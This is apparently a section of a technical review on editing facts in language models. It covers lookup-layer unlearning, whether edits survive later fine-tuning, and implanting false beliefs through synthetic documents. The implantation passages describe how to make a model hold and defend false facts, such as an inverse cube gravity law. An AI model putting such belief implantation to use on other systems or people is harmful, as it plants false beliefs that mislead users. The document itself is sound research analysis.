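Most of the edits discussed so far changed layers that the editing method fixed in advance, and old answers often seemed to return through parts of the model the edits hadn't changed. If an edit fails because it misses the place where the model looks up a fact, training that place should make the original answer harder to recover. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* by training new answers into different parts of Google's Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3-8B.

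### Finding the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues distinguish two stages of recall. During "lookup", MLPs add information such as an athlete's sport to the subject's representation, and "extraction" later turns that information into an answer. An edit to extraction alone could leave the original sport in the residual stream, where the model might still use it to answer a different kind of question.

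To find the lookup layers, the researchers used 1,567 athletes who play football, baseball or basketball. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. Probe accuracy climbed steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so the researchers took the MLPs in those layers as the lookup.

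Probes of this kind don't work on CounterFact because its answers don't fall into a few categories. Guo and colleagues instead used path patching, which corrupts only what one component sends to another. They first found the heads and MLPs that directly changed the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one, and treated these as the extraction components. Then they looked for MLPs that changed the same difference through the extraction components, and treated those as the lookup.

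They compared this with causal tracing and with attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing. Both methods score a component by its effect on the model's output, and both tended to select later MLPs. But their selections sometimes overlapped heavily with the lookup MLPs. For one set of 16 CounterFact facts, the components chosen by causal tracing included 36% of the weights in the lookup MLPs and 30% of those in the extraction MLPs. For attribution patching, the figures were 9% and 60%. So an edit guided by causal tracing can change lookup as well as extraction.

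The training was the same whichever components they chose. Gradient descent minimised

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{injection}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{SFT}}$$

where the three terms reward the new answers, correct answers to other facts, and good predictions of ordinary text. Only the chosen components could change, and most of the selections had equal numbers of weights. As in ROME, no term refers to the original answer.

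The edits worked about equally well on the training prompts, no matter which part of the model the researchers edited. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing doesn't predict edit success. The location did make a difference in tests of whether the original answer could come back.

### Recovering the original answer

One test turned the prompts into multiple-choice questions. After edits that gave 16 or 64 athletes a different sport, the lookup-edited models picked the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited anywhere else. The options include both the old and new answers, so copying from the prompt doesn't obviously favor either one.

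The lookup edits had little advantage when the researchers reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf. The model could learn that as a single general rule, without changing what it stores about each athlete. On CounterFact, the lookup edits again did best on multiple-choice questions.

In a related experiment, models were trained to stop answering "basketball" when asked which sport a basketball player plays, without being taught a new answer. The table shows how often they still answered "basketball".

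| Components trained | Training prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |

When training changed only the components that attribution patching identified, the model never gave the old answer to the original prompt but still picked it from a list three times out of four. The edit had clearly suppressed the old fact without removing it. Training the whole model avoided most of this problem, so knowing exactly where the model looks up the fact helped less than avoiding a bad choice of components.

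In a harder test, Guo and colleagues retrained the model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. The retraining data don't include the athletes in the test, so any knowledge of their sports must have remained in the model after the edit. Accuracy on the original sports returned to as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing, but only to about 20% after lookup edits.

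Guessing among three sports would score 33%, so the 63% is good evidence that the original associations had survived. The 20% is below chance, which suggests that the lookup-edited models often kept giving the wrong sport they had learned. It doesn't mean that a fifth of the old knowledge remained.

The gap comes from this one task. Training the whole model, all its MLPs or a random selection of components gave results that Guo and colleagues call competitive with lookup. On CounterFact, no edited model relearned more than 7% of the held-out answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the test was too weak for those facts, which seems right, since even the edits that did badly on multiple-choice questions showed little relearning.

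In their last test, they again used probes, training them on athletes whose sports they hadn't edited and then applying them to the edited athletes. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes identified the original sport in nearly every case at some early layers. After lookup edits, the probes identified it least often, and their readings moved fairly steadily towards the new sport.

This experiment leaves the edit in place, unlike those that delete weights, so the original sport is present in the same forward pass that produces the new answer. Part of the result is inevitable, because training a later layer can't change the output of an earlier one. A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. But the result shows that a model can represent the old answer internally while giving the new one, and that this depends on where the edit is.

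The tests support the claim that changing the lookup makes an old answer harder to recover than changing its extraction does, most clearly for athletes' sports. But in Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs did about as well on the probes as targeting the lookup, so the tests don't show that the lookup has to be located precisely.

Guo and colleagues didn't test ROME or MEMIT edits. Both methods change early or middle MLPs, so their edits are probably closer to lookup edits than to extraction edits. But the lookup for athletes covered six or seven layers and ROME changes only one, so it could leave part of the lookup intact. According to *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, badly chosen weights are also part of the reason fine-tuning has a poor record as an editing method. The paper's own method, which also makes repeated passes over all the edits instead of finishing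 one at a time, sustained 100,000 edits.

### How much of an edit survives fine-tuning

Retraining on the true answers is a deliberate attempt to recover them. Developers also fine-tune models for unrelated purposes, and this can weaken an edit even when the training data contains nothing about the original answer.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and 50 in Llama3-8B, choosing facts that each model already answered correctly with some confidence. They also tracked 100 unedited facts per model. Every edit succeeded before fine-tuning. GPT-2 XL was then fine-tuned in one of four ways: on web text, on other CounterFact facts, to classify film reviews, or to follow instructions. Llama3-8B was fine-tuned only to follow instructions. An edit counted as surviving if the new answer was still the model's top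 prediction, not counting words such as "the".

The table shows the results for Llama3-8B. MALMEN is a method of the same type as MEND.

| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Unedited facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The unedited facts had already fallen from 100% to around 80% after the edit, and the later training lowered that figure barely any further. So even MALMEN's edits were more fragile than they look in the table, because they lost nearly a fifth of their successes during the fine-tuning.

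In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits survived worst after most kinds of training but best after training on other CounterFact facts. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties the edit to CounterFact's style of prompt. Averaged over prompts, the new answers decayed faster than the answers to unedited facts, even though the new answers started with a probability above 99% and the others with about 60%.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) covered more models and far more edits. They fine-tuned edited models on commonsense questions, either updating every weight or using LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. The table gives success rates for 1,000 edits from zsRE, where an edit succeeds only if the new answer ranks first.

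| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama2-7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Full fine-tuning barely affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of the AlphaEdit edits in the other two models. Cheng and colleagues think AlphaEdit's filter may explain some of this, because later training can overwrite the directions the filter leaves for edits without worsening the predictions being trained, but they don't test this directly.

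They also report an edit flip ratio, the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. Their headline figure is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J after LoRA fine-tuning. But the success rate in that setting fell from 89.8% to 50.0%. If both measures scored edits the same way, at least 44% of the successful edits would have had to fail. The success rates seem safer to use.

### What replaces a lost edit

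The replacement account predicts that a third answer will usually take over as an edit weakens, while the other two predict that the original will return.

Wen and Zhang followed the output probabilities as GPT-2 XL trained on web text after ROME edits. The new answer fell quickly, and related terms took its place, such as another country where the answer had been a country. The original answer stayed improbable. One edit made Apple the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5:

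| Stage | Most probable answers |
|---|---|
| Before editing | Microsoft 25.8%, Nokia 20.1% |
| After the edit | Apple 99.2%, Nokia 0.4% |
| After 0.4 passes through the training text | Apple 29.7%, Intel 17.9% |
| After 2 passes | Intel 24.7%, Nokia 14.7%, Google 8% |

Microsoft never got back into the top three. Wen and Zhang take results like this as a sign that ROME erases the previous knowledge.

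Their training data may also have lowered the probability of original answers such as "Microsoft". To avoid teaching the model the facts under test, they removed all text containing words from the prompts or the original answers, so the model kept seeing words like "Intel" but not "Microsoft". Missing words alone don't destroy an intact association, though, since the answers for unedited facts survived the same filtering. The original association was therefore probably no longer intact in the edited model, at least as far as its output was concerned.

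Fine-tuning can disable a ROME edit without restoring the old value, but this doesn't show that ROME erased the association from the weights. Deleting the top components of a ROME-edited matrix restores GPT-2 XL's original output in most cases. The two results are compatible because deletion removes the whole update, including the part that subtracts the old value. Fine-tuning leaves much of the update in place but changes the keys that reach it or how later layers read its output. The new value can then stop working while the old one stays missing, and the model relies on other associations, such as a general tendency to name a technology company. We would expect this if ROME mostly replaces the old value in the forward pass.

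Cheng and colleagues' results are more mixed. In one of their examples, the answer went from Paris to Philadelphia to London. In another, the original answer did return. The edit changed the origin of the television programme *Savdhaan India @ 11* from India to Poland, and after fine-tuning the answer was India again. But the programme's name contains the word "India", so the model could have copied it.

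Their CounterFact scores give broader evidence, because an edit fails there only when the model scores the original answer above the new one. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits and full fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL scored the new answer higher in 21.9% of cases, almost the same as the 22.2% that Meng and colleagues found for the unedited model. The ranking of the two answers seems to have returned to what it was before editing, which is hard to explain if the edits had erased all information about the original answers.

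In Llama2, the new answer still won in 48.6% of cases, compared with 20% in a sample of 100 before editing. A rate near half could mean that the model no longer favoured either answer, or that about two-thirds of the edits had failed completely while the rest survived, and the averages don't show which.

The original answer can also outscore the new one much more easily than it can become the model's actual reply. It could again score higher than Philadelphia but still lower than London. Wen and Zhang's results and the GPT-2 XL figure are therefore compatible, but they come from different editors and different kinds of training, and nobody has measured both outcomes on the same edits.

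Fine-tuning can also make a failed edit succeed. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, an edit was supposed to change the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model answered "United States", and it answered "English" only after fine-tuning on unrelated questions. Cheng and colleagues suspect that other edits from the same batch had been interfering. So a model's answer immediately after an edit doesn't always show what the edit has put into the weights.

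### Training or freezing the edited layers

Wen and Zhang found that leaving an edited layer alone during later training helped preserve the edit. They placed edits in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, then trained five adjacent layers at a time. The edits survived worst when those five layers were centred on layer 10. When Wen and Zhang instead placed edits in layer 1 and trained only the layers above 40, the edits survived as well as unedited facts. The choice of layers to train made little difference to the unedited facts. This fits their suggestion that pretraining spreads a fact over more layers than an edit does.

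Cheng and colleagues reached a different conclusion with AlphaEdit edits in Llama2. The table shows how often the new answer outscored the original on CounterFact.

| Layers fine-tuned | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 100% |
| Edited layers only | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| All except the edited layers | 72.0% | 60.3% |
| All layers, as given in this comparison | 98.0% | 90.6% |
| All layers, as given for Llama2 in the main results | 61.0% | 56.9% |

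They conclude, surprisingly, that training some of the layers removes more edits than training all of them. But the 98.0% and 90.6% are identical to their main results for GPT-2 XL with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, so these figures may come from the wrong model. With the corresponding figures for Llama2, in the last row, training all the layers removes slightly more edits than either alternative.

Freezing the edited layers did little to protect the edits, which decayed almost as much as when only those layers were trained. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wen and Zhang's results, because they trained only a few layers at a time, or only the last ones. Training every layer except the edited ones changes both the layers before the edit, which produce its key, and all the layers after it, which read its value. An edit seems to depend on these layers as well as its own weights, so freezing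 the edited matrix can't preserve the edit if the earlier layers no longer produce the right key.

### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of texts that take a fact for granted, whereas a direct edit gives it one statement of the fact. For each false fact in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with a description of a world in which it is true and used a language model to turn the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 facts this way, one at a time, and compared the results with those from AlphaEdit and from system prompts written to persuade the model.

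Several tests challenged the implanted facts. In one, a prompt told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. Another asked the model to find the errors in a text containing the implanted fact. In a third, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Models trained on documents kept most of the implanted facts and often defended them in the debate, while prompted models frequently gave them up.

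AlphaEdit did badly throughout, but much of its failure came before any challenge. The edited models rarely used the new fact in related tasks, so a challenge often had little to overturn. The comparison also puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to break a long description into many subject-object pairs. Writing more versions of each pair did not consistently improve the results. These results are better evidence of how well AlphaEdit can install a complex story than of how often its successful edits give way to the original answer.

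A model can also return to its old answers after document training. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used this law to solve physics problems. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly said the law was false. The request implied that the text contained an error, but the model still had to find it. It evidently kept enough of its earlier physics to do so, and which answer it gave depended on the question.

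Resurfacing was mostly a problem for facts like this one, which contradict basic knowledge. For more plausible facts, giving the model longer to think made little difference. Slocum and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, switched between the false and true answers in at most 10% of its chains of reasoning. In one chain, the model, which had been taught to bake cakes at 450°F, noted that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. The original answer was available to the model, though it could have learned the contrast between the two temperatures from the synthetic documents.

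The later study *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) shortened the process by training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists, using 200 to 500 documents per fact. It compared this model with 25 others, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the facts held up less well under repeated objections than those in the separately trained models.

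Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on models' internal representations to tell true statements of general knowledge from false ones, then applied the probes to statements of the implanted and original facts. After document training, the probes mostly classed the implanted fact as true and the original as false, except for the most implausible facts. Persuasive prompts had the same effect without changing any weights, so this result isn't evidence that training erased the original fact.

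A stricter version looked for any direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that separated implanted false facts from true ones. Such a direction distinguished most of the implanted facts, whichever method had implanted them. The exceptions were facts implanted by document training, namely all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model had no original answers about the later events, so only those three facts are evidence about competition between old and new. A detectable fact isn't necessarily weak, since the synthetic documents use unusually many words expressing surprise and the probe may have responded to that.

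Document training also leaves signs of the implanted topic in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such signs, and Slocum and colleagues found them even when the model was processing unrelated web text. The signs were fainter when training used fewer documents or mixed in ordinary text. They show what the training was about, but not what happened to the original answer.

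The size of the weight change doesn't seem to explain the difference in robustness. ROME's update has rank one and the usual document training used updates of rank 64, but Slocum and colleagues also got strong results from rank-one updates when they trained for ten passes instead of one. Those updates were trained on many more examples than a direct edit uses. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description, rather than on varied documents, answered direct questions about as well but used the fact less when reasoning about related questions.

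Training on varied documents might change the lookup itself, as Guo and colleagues' more robust edits did, or it might add a new association that many kinds of prompt can trigger while the old one remains. No circuit-level study seems to have examined how old facts resurface after new ones are implanted this way, so the heads and MLPs that bring back the inverse square law are unknown. A good first step would be to measure how much each component contributes to the old and new answers, both in the physics problem and in the request for criticism.
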